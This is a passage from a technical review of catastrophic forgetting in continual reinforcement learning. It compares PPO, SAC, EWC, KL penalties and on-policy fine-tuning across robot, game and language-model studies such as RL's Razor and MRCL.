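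PPO's forward transfer was near zero (−0.007), so it learned tasks in sequence about as fast as alone. Its low scores therefore come mainly from learning these tasks poorly within a million steps. We can't tell how much of this poor learning is due to clipping, because PPO and SAC differ in many other ways and the study has no PPO run with a different clip setting.

### Parking a car in four kinds of space

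In another comparison, SAC retained earlier tasks much longer than PPO. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained agents to park a simulated car in perpendicular spaces, then in spaces at 25°, then at 50°, and finally in parallel spaces, with 500,000 steps on each task. They tested PPO, SAC and Drama, an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains a PPO policy inside that model. They ran PPO and SAC five times each and Drama three times.

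PPO and Drama lost most of their skill at perpendicular parking soon after the first task switch, while SAC kept it until about step 1.25 million. Nolle and colleagues attribute this to SAC's replay buffer, which held a million steps and, unlike in Continual World, kept its contents when the task changed. Perpendicular parking still made up half of the buffer at step 1 million, a quarter at 1.25 million and none at 1.5 million. SAC was in effect training on several tasks at once, and it began to forget the oldest one as the data from that task ran out.

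Full replay also prevented most forgetting in Continual World, but it left the agent hardly able to learn. The parking tasks share one reward formula, so the old tasks' values probably didn't dominate the new tasks' values in the critic.

PPO's average success rate on the first three tasks fell by 0.904 between the end of each task's training and the end of the sequence. A success rate can't exceed 1, so its final average on these tasks was at most about 10%. This is the clearest evidence in the parking and Continual World experiments that clipping alone preserves almost none of the earlier performance. When Nolle and colleagues picked a task at random for each episode, all three agents did about as well as agents trained on one task. A single policy can therefore park in all four kinds of space, so the loss came from training on the tasks in sequence rather than from conflicting goals.

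Adding EWC to PPO reduced the fall only to between 0.764 and 0.820. Raising the penalty weight from 0.5 to 10 halved the small benefit that early training gave to tasks the agent hadn't yet seen, but it changed the fall by less than 0.01. This suggests that even the largest weight may have been too small to protect the old tasks.

The order of tasks affected how well the agents learned. When Nolle and colleagues reversed the order, so that parallel parking came first, PPO and Drama again forgot after each switch, and SAC again retained a task while samples from it remained in the replay buffer. But all the agents did worse at diagonal and perpendicular parking than when they trained on those tasks alone or began with perpendicular spaces. Nolle and colleagues suggest that parallel parking created a bias that made the later tasks harder to learn.

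That bias may have come from a badly designed reward. The reward depended on the difference between the car's heading and the target heading, so a car facing the wrong way in a parallel space had to turn 180° to earn full reward, even though either direction would be fine. PPO reached only about 60% success on parallel parking after a million steps, and solving the task required a new reward and new training settings. So the reversed sequence began with a task that the agents couldn't learn properly. Beginning with a hard but well-posed task might have a different effect, and the study tried only two of the 24 possible orders.

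Graham's 2023 master's thesis, *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (posted online in August 2026), tested whether task similarity affects forgetting. An agent learned to reach a goal in a graph in as few steps as possible, then trained on a second graph whose similarity to the first varied. Over a hundred trials, the severity of forgetting varied a lot, and Graham found no statistically significant effect of similarity on its own. The similarity scores were unevenly spread, which makes an effect harder to detect.

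Her agent used Q-learning with a table that stores the estimated value of each action. Training on the second graph can change only the entries the agent visits. Forgetting here is direct overwriting and doesn't involve shared parameters, so the result is weak evidence about neural networks. The agent also had no limit on policy updates.

Studies of supervised learning don't give a simple rule for how task similarity affects forgetting either. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał et al., 2024) describes one study that found the most forgetting at intermediate similarity. It also describes a study of linear regression that found the same pattern when the learner saw each task once, but the most forgetting at high similarity when the learner kept returning to the tasks.

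### Losing skills for states the agent no longer visits

The same 2024 paper showed that forgetting can ruin training even when there is only one task. An agent often starts with skills for situations it won't meet until late in the task. It loses those skills while learning the early part and has to relearn them when it reaches the later part.

Wołczyk and colleagues found that a tight clip did not preserve an agent's existing skill in NetHack, a game in which the player explores a randomly generated dungeon. They started from a network trained to imitate a strong rule-based bot. The network scored over 5,000 points, but the imitation was imperfect and it rarely got past the first level. They then continued training with a version of PPO with a clip of 0.1, half the usual width. The score fell to 647, below the 776 of an agent trained from scratch.

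They then added penalties for departing from the pre-trained policy. Two of these penalties use the KL divergence KL(old ‖ new), where "old" is the pre-trained policy, but compute it on different states. Cloning uses stored states, as before, and *kickstarting* uses the states the agent currently visits.

| Training on NetHack | Average score over 1,000 games |
|---|---|
| From scratch | 776 |
| Pre-trained, no protection | 647 |
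| Pre-trained, EWC | 3,976 |
| Pre-trained, cloning | 7,610 |
| Pre-trained, kickstarting | 10,588 |

Kickstarting performed best in NetHack, so a KL penalty on states the current policy visits can work when the reference policy stays frozen and already plays the early game well. Kickstarting did less well on a puzzle level deeper in the dungeon, because the agent didn't reach it early in training and the penalty therefore didn't cover it, while cloning kept training on the puzzle from stored games. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the kickstarting penalty started at a quarter of the cloning penalty's weight and faded during training, while the cloning penalty stayed constant.

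On the other two tests, the pre-trained policy knew only the later part of the task. In one, a simulated arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, unplug a peg and push an object around a wall in one episode. The policy started with perfect success on the last two stages. With plain SAC, success on the final stage dropped to zero within 100,000 steps, before the arm had learned the first two stages. Pre-training then gave no benefit over starting from scratch. With cloning, the arm completed all four stages 80% of the time (at least 20 seeds). Larger networks did not eliminate the forgetting.

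The other test was the video game Montezuma's Revenge, with PPO again clipped at 0.1 and a policy pre-trained from the seventh room onwards. The policy's success rate in that room fell considerably while it learned the earlier rooms. The rate began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent reached the room again, but didn't return to its original level. Cloning and EWC kept the rate stable. Kickstarting failed completely in both tests because it pulled the agent towards the pre-trained policy's behaviour in early states, where that policy had never learned what to do.

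The language models of Shen and colleagues, described earlier, had similar losses. Replaying past successes raised the final training reward in all six settings the researchers plotted.

### Why small updates don't prevent it

Wołczyk and colleagues give an example with two states and a single parameter θ. From the starting state, the agent moves to the second state with probability θ. Once there, it stays with probability |2θ − 1|. A step earns 1 if it ends in the second state, 0 if the agent waits at the start, and −1 if it falls back to the start. Pre-training in the second state alone can leave θ at 0, so the agent always stays in the second state but never gets there from the start. With θ = 1, it would always reach the second state and stay there, earning a return of 10 when γ = 0.9.

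Now the agent trains from the start. Raising θ slightly above 0 helps it leave the start but also makes it fall back more often. If it follows the exact gradient, it stops at θ = 0.11, where the return is 2.22 and the agent falls back from the second state 22% of the time. Any tighter limit on the size of the updates only makes the agent reach this poor policy later.

Their second example shows what a limit on visited states misses. An agent walks right to fetch an apple and then left to carry it home. It observes −c on the way out and +c on the way back, and it moves right with probability

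1 / (1 + e^−(w·o + b))

where o is the observation and w and b are the parameters. Suppose that gradient training on the way back, starting with both parameters at zero, has taught the agent to go left 99% of the time. It then trains on the way out until it goes right 99% of the time there.

With c = 1, the changes in w and b cancel on the way back, and the agent still goes left 99% of the time. With c = 0.1, the two observations are so similar that the policy depends almost entirely on b. By the time the agent has learned the way out, it goes left on the way back only about 1% of the time. That takes about 20 updates under a KL limit of 0.01, and each update satisfies the limit on the states the agent visits.

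The agent can't correct the damage during those updates because it hasn't yet reached the apple and so collects no reward on the way home. In the experiments, forgetting increased when the apple was farther away, which delays the return trip, and when c was smaller. Neural networks have far more parameters, but they can also share parameters between visited and unvisited states and receive no data from the unvisited ones.

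### Sweeps of the update limit

These experiments show that PPO forgets at its usual settings, but not how forgetting changes as the limit on policy updates tightens. Testing that would require training the same agent on the same tasks under a range of limits and recording its return on every old task throughout. The parking and NetHack studies measured performance on old tasks but kept PPO's clip fixed. Liu and colleagues varied the clip on successive game levels but evaluated the agent only on the level it was learning.

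The closest experiment is the ant wrestling contest described earlier, in which Kaplanis and colleagues varied the KL penalty on each PPO update. The contest had no separate old and new goals, so it doesn't show what would happen after a change of reward.

A sweep over update limits would need to avoid a problem seen with the L2 penalty in Continual World. If every run stops after the same number of steps, the tightest limits will show the least forgetting simply because the agent has learned little of the new task. A fair comparison would use runs that have reached the same success on the new task, so the tightly limited runs would need more steps. This comparison would show no difference in forgetting for the two-action agent that can't see which goal is active, because its returns on the two goals always sum to 1.

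A neural network that can tell the tasks apart might behave differently, since smaller steps could lead it to a solution that changes its policy on the old task less. Recording the old-task KL alongside the current-task KL would show whether this happens.

Such a sweep would be easiest in simulation, but the results might not carry over to physical robots. *CIDER* (2026) trains a policy on six real manipulation tasks in sequence and, after each stage, tests it on every task so far, with 100 trials per task in five sets of 20. Separate policies trained on one task each succeeded in all 20 trials, so the difficulty of a task can't explain a failure after sequential training. Testing many different limits this way would take a lot of robot time.

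## Forgetting measured in language and vision-language models

The robot and game experiments show that agents forget, but not how forgetting grows with the distance the policy has moved. Experiments with language models come closer to showing this, though their results conflict, partly because "old task" has two meanings. A language model gains many abilities in *pre-training*, when it learns to predict text, and developers then *fine-tune* it on particular tasks. Some studies test whether fine-tuning damages the abilities from pre-training. Others fine-tune a model on several tasks in a row and test how much it forgets of the earlier ones.

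Most of these studies compare two ways of fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers from people or another model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a program rewards the correct ones.

### One new task

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model on maths questions, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They tested each fine-tuned model on six general benchmarks of skills such as common sense, factual knowledge and programming. In a robotics version, they trained a model to pick up a can and checked whether it could still open and close drawers. For the language models, they used GRPO with the KL penalty weight set to zero.

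Because a run that learns little usually forgets little, they trained dozens of models with different learning rates and batch sizes and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that each method reached. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept almost all their performance on the general benchmarks, while the supervised models lost a lot. The gap was widest in maths, where even small gains from supervised training came with a sharp fall on the general benchmarks. With supervised training on chemistry, models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters all had the same trade-off.

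Benchmark scores can fall for superficial reasons, such as a model picking up a new answer format. To check for this, researchers compared how the models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs internally before and after fine-tuning. On a scale where 1 means that the relations between paragraphs haven't changed, models scored 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised training.

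### Current-task KL as a predictor of forgetting

Finding out what determines forgetting required far more runs than are practical with a language model, so the experiments used a toy version called ParityMNIST. A small network learned from 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 images of clothing. For a digit, it had to name any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct answers to a picture of a 6. The network then trained further on digits only, and forgetting was measured by how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

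With about 500 trained versions per method, they fitted a curve of forgetting against each of several measures of change. The R² of a fit is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for:

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(old ‖ new) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(new ‖ old) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation on the new task | 0.80 |
| Fisher-weighted distance between parameters | 0.58 |
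| Change in the network's internal activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Sum of absolute parameter changes | 0.34 |

Supervised and reinforcement learning runs fell on the same curve, so a run's current-task KL predicted its forgetting under either method. In the language models, the same kind of curve had an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal attributed the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

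An extra input marked each image as a digit or clothing, so the two tasks shared no states and the bounds derived earlier don't explain this result. The link must come from the shared parameters. In this network, training that changed the digit answers a lot also tended to disturb the clothing answers. The curve may look different for another network or another pair of tasks.

*RL's Razor* leaves the obvious rival predictor, the old-task KL, out of its comparison on the grounds that nobody can measure it for a large language model, whose earlier abilities have no clear boundary. In the toy experiment, however, the clothing images were available, so it could have been measured. The Fisher-weighted distance approximates the old-task KL, because the Fisher matrix was computed on old-task inputs, but the approximation is quadratic and accurate only near the old parameters. Its score of 0.58 is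 therefore weak evidence of how well the old-task KL itself would have done.

A correlation doesn't show that KL causes forgetting either, since a higher learning rate could raise both. So they changed the KL directly by choosing different labels. Suppose the pre-trained network gives each of the five even digits a probability of 20% when it sees a 6. It is already right and doesn't need to change. One supervised run labelled every even digit 0, and learning that rule fully gives a KL of ln 5 = 1.61 nats, in GRPO's order. Another drew the label at random from 0 and 4, which gives 0.92 nats. For the test, they calculated the labels that reach full accuracy with the smallest possible KL from the pre-trained network, which means keeping its own answers and removing the wrong ones.

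Supervised training on these labels kept more of the old skill than reinforcement learning did. A supervised model trained on the outputs of a reinforcement-learning model also reached the same trade-off as its teacher. So in the toy setting, the advantage of reinforcement learning came from the answers it led the network to give, and supervised training could match or beat it with the right examples.

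### Why learning from its own answers keeps a model close

Data are *on-policy* when the current version of the model being trained generated them. GRPO always uses such data, which limits how far the model can move even without a KL penalty. An answer the model would generate once in a million attempts will almost never appear among the 64 answers these experiments sampled per prompt, so training can't reinforce it.

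The difference in KL can be large. Suppose a model solves a problem 10% of the time. If training removes the wrong answers and keeps the relative probabilities of the correct ones, the KL from the new model to the old one is ln 10, or 2.3 nats for the whole answer. Suppose instead that the model learns to reproduce one particular 500-token answer from another model. Even if the old model gave each token a probability of 82%, it would have written that exact text with probability e⁻⁹⁹, so the KL is 99 nats. Supervised training on many examples rarely goes that far, but it pulls the model towards someone else's wording as well as towards the correct answer.

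An experiment on the chemistry questions supports this account. Reinforcement learning also differs from supervised training in that it lowers the probability of wrong answers. To separate the two differences, *RL's Razor* compared four methods:

| Method | Who writes the answers | Learns from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | the model itself | yes |
| REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | the model itself | no |
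| SimPO | other models | yes |
| Supervised fine-tuning | other models | no |

The two methods that used the model's own answers caused less forgetting and reached the same accuracy with a much smaller KL divergence. Learning from wrong answers made little difference.

A theorem also states that, for tasks with a single step and a reward of 0 or 1, policy gradients converge to the fully correct policy with the smallest KL from the starting one. The proof treats training as a repeated cycle: keep the correct samples, fit the policy to them, and sample again. It assumes that the fit in each cycle is almost exact and that the set of possible policies has a convenient shape, which sets of neural network policies generally lack.

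In a lookup table, the natural gradient update from the earlier section satisfies the conclusion. Two correct answers have the same advantage, so the update multiplies both probabilities by the same factor and keeps their ratio fixed. Plain gradients raise the probability of an already likely answer faster. Suppose a model gives two correct answers 40% and 20% and a wrong one 40%. Small plain-gradient steps that bring its success to 99% also shift the ratio of the correct answers from 2:1 to about 8:1. The KL is then 0.59 nats, while the minimum for 99% success is 0.46. Plain policy gradients therefore tend towards nearby solutions but don't reach the nearest one, and in a long run the preference for one answer keeps growing.

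On-policy sampling acts like a limit on each update's distance from the current model, so, like the limits in TRPO and PPO, it doesn't cap the total distance over a long sequence. It also affects only which of several equally rewarded solutions the model learns. The two-action agent that can't see its goal will still switch from A to B, because only B is rewarded. A change of 2.3 nats per answer is also large by the standard of the earlier bound, which guarantees a loss of at most 0.1 only if the KL is at most 0.02 nats and is measured on the old prompts.

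### Selective updates as another explanation

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, explain the same advantage differently. They trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on seven tasks in turn, from school science questions to medical images. Accuracy was on average 10.4 points below each task's best score after supervised training, and 2.3 points below after GRPO. GRPO's final average of 60.0% was close to the 62.9% of a supervised model trained on all seven tasks together.

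The supervised model also lost general abilities. On MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, its score with reasoning prompts fell from 47.5% to 30.6%, while the GRPO model's rose slightly to 48.3%. Training on the tasks one after another can't explain most of that fall, because supervised training on all the tasks at once also lowered the score by 14.3 points. The supervised runs used a learning rate ten times that of the reinforcement learning runs, so larger update steps may explain part of the gap.

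Their explanation starts from how GRPO computes advantages. If all eight answers to a prompt earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the reward causes no update. This happens on questions the model already answers reliably and on questions far too hard for it. Supervised training still pushes the model towards the example answer in both cases.

The evidence for this is indirect. Lai and colleagues sorted training questions by whether the starting model ever solved them. Training on solvable questions was stable, while training only on unsolved ones raised accuracy at first and then lowered it. This shows which questions help the model learn, but not which ones protect old skills. Another of their results is evidence against the claim. When they removed the unsolved questions before training, leaving 37% to 81% of each dataset, forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points. They acknowledge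 that nobody has yet directly measured how updates on one task interfere with another.

### Testing the explanations against each other

Chen, Razin and colleagues tested the role of the advantage in *Retaining by Doing*. They fine-tuned four language models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle, and measured the average change on other tasks, including mathematics and two safety tests. Besides GRPO, they tried REINFORCE, an older algorithm that weights each answer by its reward without comparing it with the rest of its group. In each cell of the table, the first number is the change on the new task in percentage points and the second is the average change on the others:

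| Model and new task | Supervised | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | +25.2 / −27.8 | +17.8 / −7.7 | +18.4 / −3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | +11.1 / −38.5 | +8.6 / +0.1 | +14.6 / +0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic | +25.5 / −36.4 | +7.5 / +0.8 | +60.4 / +0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | +24.2 / −5.6 | +5.7 / −2.9 | +17.0 / −0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | +9.4 / −14.6 | +6.4 / +0.6 | +8.4 / −0.2 |
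| Qwen 7B, arithmetic | +10.4 / −29.2 | +11.9 / +0.1 | +29.2 / +0.3 |

REINFORCE usually learned less than GRPO, and that alone could explain why it forgot little. But on arithmetic with the Qwen model, it learned slightly more than supervised training and forgot nothing, while the supervised model lost 29 points elsewhere. So GRPO's way of computing advantages can't be necessary for retention. The selective-update account could still be partly right, because REINFORCE with rewards of 0 and 1 also makes no update on questions the model always gets wrong.

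Chen, Razin and colleagues conclude that on-policy data are the main cause. They also tested how fresh the data need to be. Forgetting was severe when the starting model generated all the training answers in advance and supervised training used only the correct ones. When the current model generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, supervised training matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary supervised training with little or no forgetting.

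The KL account does not easily explain why supervised training on correct answers that the starting model had written in advance damaged the language models. These answers are samples from the KL-minimal distribution, the kind that worked so well in ParityMNIST. One possible reason for the difference is that a digit has only ten possible labels, so the network can learn the whole distribution. A long text has countless versions, and a model that trains repeatedly on a few of them can end up imitating those texts and move away from the distribution that produced them. Generating new answers in each round would correct this.

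Their toy model suggests why on-policy learning might protect old skills. The ideal policy has two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. A policy with a single bell curve has to move away from the old curve to reach the new one, and on-policy learning then forgets slightly more than supervised learning, losing 0.70 of the overlap with the old curve against 0.64. If the policy has two bell curves, on-policy learning moves only the spare one and leaves the old one almost unchanged, while supervised learning also takes probability from the old one. However, the ideal policy here includes the old behaviour, which a reward for the new task alone usually leaves out.

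Chen, Razin and colleagues also report that the link between forgetting and KL from the starting model does not always hold in their experiments.

### Five recent tasks in a row

Luo and colleagues doubt that these tests were hard enough. The datasets that Lai and colleagues used date from 2018 to 2023, and the model from 2025, so the model may have met similar material in pre-training. A skill that pre-training has already instilled is easier to keep. Their own benchmark, MRCL (Multimodal Reasoning Continual Learning), uses only datasets released between May and October 2025. A model learns five tasks in this order:

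1. Questions about symptoms and surgery in medical images (about 1,400 training examples).
2. Finding the one shortest path through a map (1,500). The test includes longer paths than any in training, and an answer counts only if every step is right.
3. Maths problems with diagrams (5,700).
4. Picture puzzles (6,000).
5. Reading financial charts (8,000).

The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of vision-language models of three sizes. It gives the average over tasks of the model's accuracy right after training on each one, then the average over the same tasks at the end of the sequence. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that clips the probability ratio of a whole answer.

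| Method | 2B, after each task | 2B, at the end | 4B, after each task | 4B, at the end | 8B, after each task | 8B, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 57.53 | 35.33 | 62.77 | 40.30 | 62.59 | 42.59 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 55.90 | 44.29 | 59.34 | 48.46 | 66.06 | 56.56 |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 48.82 | 42.32 | 58.67 | 52.15 | not run | not run |
| GSPO | 64.70 | 49.89 | 70.07 | 55.93 | 69.36 | 55.56 |

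Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised training at every size, but it still caused a lot. GSPO learned the new tasks best and lost about 14 points on average. Luo and colleagues' method for protecting old tasks, described earlier, reduced these losses.

The losses differed widely between tasks. With GRPO and no penalty, the 4B model's accuracy on medical images fell gradually over the sequence, from 71.0% to 65.2%, 64.7%, 63.2% and finally 60.6%, as one would expect when the reference moves with the model. On the map task, accuracy fell from 46.1% to 11.0% after only one further task, the maths problems. GRPO may keep old general knowledge through one new task and still lose a skill that the model learned a few hundred updates earlier.

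The comparison with supervised training is less controlled, because Luo and colleagues trained the supervised models on direct answers without reasoning and the reinforcement learning models on prompts that asked for reasoning. Lai and colleagues report that Zhihao Zhang and others found that adding reasoning steps to supervised data can reduce forgetting. This difference in format may explain some of the gap in MRCL, but it can't explain the gap in *RL's Razor*, where the supervised maths examples included full reasoning from a stronger model.

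According to Luo and colleagues, Lou and others reached a similar conclusion in 2026 on classification tasks, where models trained with reinforcement learning also showed noticeable forgetting.

### Adding a KL penalty to GRPO

Luo and colleagues misread *RL's Razor* as attributing the low forgetting to GRPO's KL penalty. The language models in *RL's Razor* were trained without that penalty, and the paper claims that the KL stayed small anyway.

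Three studies tested the penalty, all on current-task data. Lai and colleagues removed it from GRPO, where its weight had been 0.01, and final accuracy over their seven tasks barely changed (59.5% without it, 60.0% with it). But without the penalty, training became unstable in the last three tasks, and they had to restart it several times from the end of the previous task. The 59.5% comes from the attempts that succeeded, so the comparison may understate how much the penalty helped. On POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the picture, the model without the penalty scored 74.2% with reasoning prompts, against 86.6% for the starting model and 88.5% for GRPO with the penalty. With direct prompts, it scored 87.6%, above the penalised model's 84.0%.

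In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues compared a weight of 0.05 with a weight of zero. The two versions had similar trade-offs between learning and forgetting, except in the Llama models trained to follow instructions.

In the MRCL results, a penalty with a weight of 0.04 reduced the average drop in accuracy between learning a task and the end of the sequence from 11.6 to 6.5 points in the 2B model and from 10.9 to 6.5 in the 4B model. In the 2B model, however, it also reduced learning by 7 points, and final accuracy was 2 points lower than without the penalty. In the 4B model, it reduced learning by less than 1 point, and final accuracy was 3.7 points higher. Luo and colleagues have argued that the penalty hampers learning without effectively preventing forgetting, which fits the 2B results better than the 4B results.

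Even these differences come almost entirely from the map task. At the end of the sequence, the 4B model solved 32.7% of the maps with the penalty and 15.3% without it, while the 2B model solved 4.4% with it and 17.1% without it. Averaged over the other four tasks, final scores with and without the penalty were within a point of each other (57.0% and 56.8% for 4B, 51.8% and 51.1% for 2B). Map scores vary widely because one wrong step makes the whole answer wrong, and we would need several runs per setting to know whether the penalty had any real effect on them.

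The penalties in these tests were also weak. With rewards between 0 and 1, the cap of R/λ derived earlier lets the model move up to 20 nats per answer from its reference at a weight of 0.05, and up to 100 at a weight of 0.01. (GRPO rescales rewards within each group, which changes the exact values.) Removing every wrong answer from a model that is right 10% of the time takes only 2.3 nats. A penalty this weak hardly restrains changes that increase reward, but it can still limit changes that don't, such as a gradual shift in wording, because no reward opposes it. This would fit the steadier training that Lai and colleagues observed. Experiments with such small weights can't show whether a strong penalty would prevent forgetting, or how much it would impair learning of the new task.

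### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between the low and high estimates of forgetting disappears once we account for how much each model had learned. In the table, "best" is an average over tasks of each task's best score for Lai and colleagues, and of its score right after training for Luo and colleagues. The last column is the points lost divided by the points gained.

| Study and method | Before training | Best | At the end | Share of the gain lost |
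|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues, supervised | 49.5% | 64.4% | 54.0% | 70% |
| Lai and colleagues, GRPO | 49.5% | 62.3% | 60.0% | 18% |
| Luo and colleagues (8B), supervised | 36.4% | 62.6% | 42.6% | 76% |
| Luo and colleagues (8B), GRPO | 35.8% | 66.1% | 56.6% | 31% |
| Luo and colleagues (8B), GSPO | 35.8% | 69.4% | 55.6% | 41% |

Supervised training lost about three-quarters of its gains in both studies. GRPO lost more in MRCL than in the earlier study, but it had also gained more, 30 points compared with 13. A model already good at a task needs to change little to improve on it and has little to lose afterwards. The older datasets therefore make reinforcement learning look more stable than it is on skills that are new to the model.

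The choice of model probably doesn't explain the difference in forgetting. Lai and colleagues also trained a newer 8-billion-parameter model, from the same family that MRCL uses, on three of their older datasets. Forgetting under GRPO was only 0.2 points, compared with 9.5 in MRCL. The sequences differ in length, and the learning rate in MRCL was five times higher, so the datasets may not fully explain the gap. Learning rate alone probably doesn't explain it either, because the language models in *RL's Razor* trained at even higher rates and kept their general abilities.

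General abilities also declined in MRCL, though less than performance on the trained tasks. Luo and colleagues tested the 8B model on eleven outside benchmark scores after the full sequence. The average fell from 59.7% to 55.0% with GRPO and to 51.0% with supervised training, but individual scores moved widely in both directions. With GRPO, a test of maths with pictures rose from 50.8% to 66.2%, while a test of reading documents fell from 68.2% to 43.3%. Four of the five training tasks involved reasoning about diagrams, puzzles, maps or charts, and similar skills improved. Testing only a few general benchmarks could therefore show gains or heavy losses in the same model, depending on which ones were chosen.

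The curve in *RL's Razor* could still hold in MRCL, since new tasks that require large changes should produce a large current-task KL, for which the curve would predict more forgetting. The collapse on the map task is harder to explain. That skill was only one task old, and after training on the maths problems the model lost 35 points on maps but only half a point on medical images. A single curve would have to predict both losses from the same KL. The current-task KL gives one number per run, so it can predict an average loss over many abilities but not which ability a model will lose. Predicting that requires measuring the change on the old tasks themselves.
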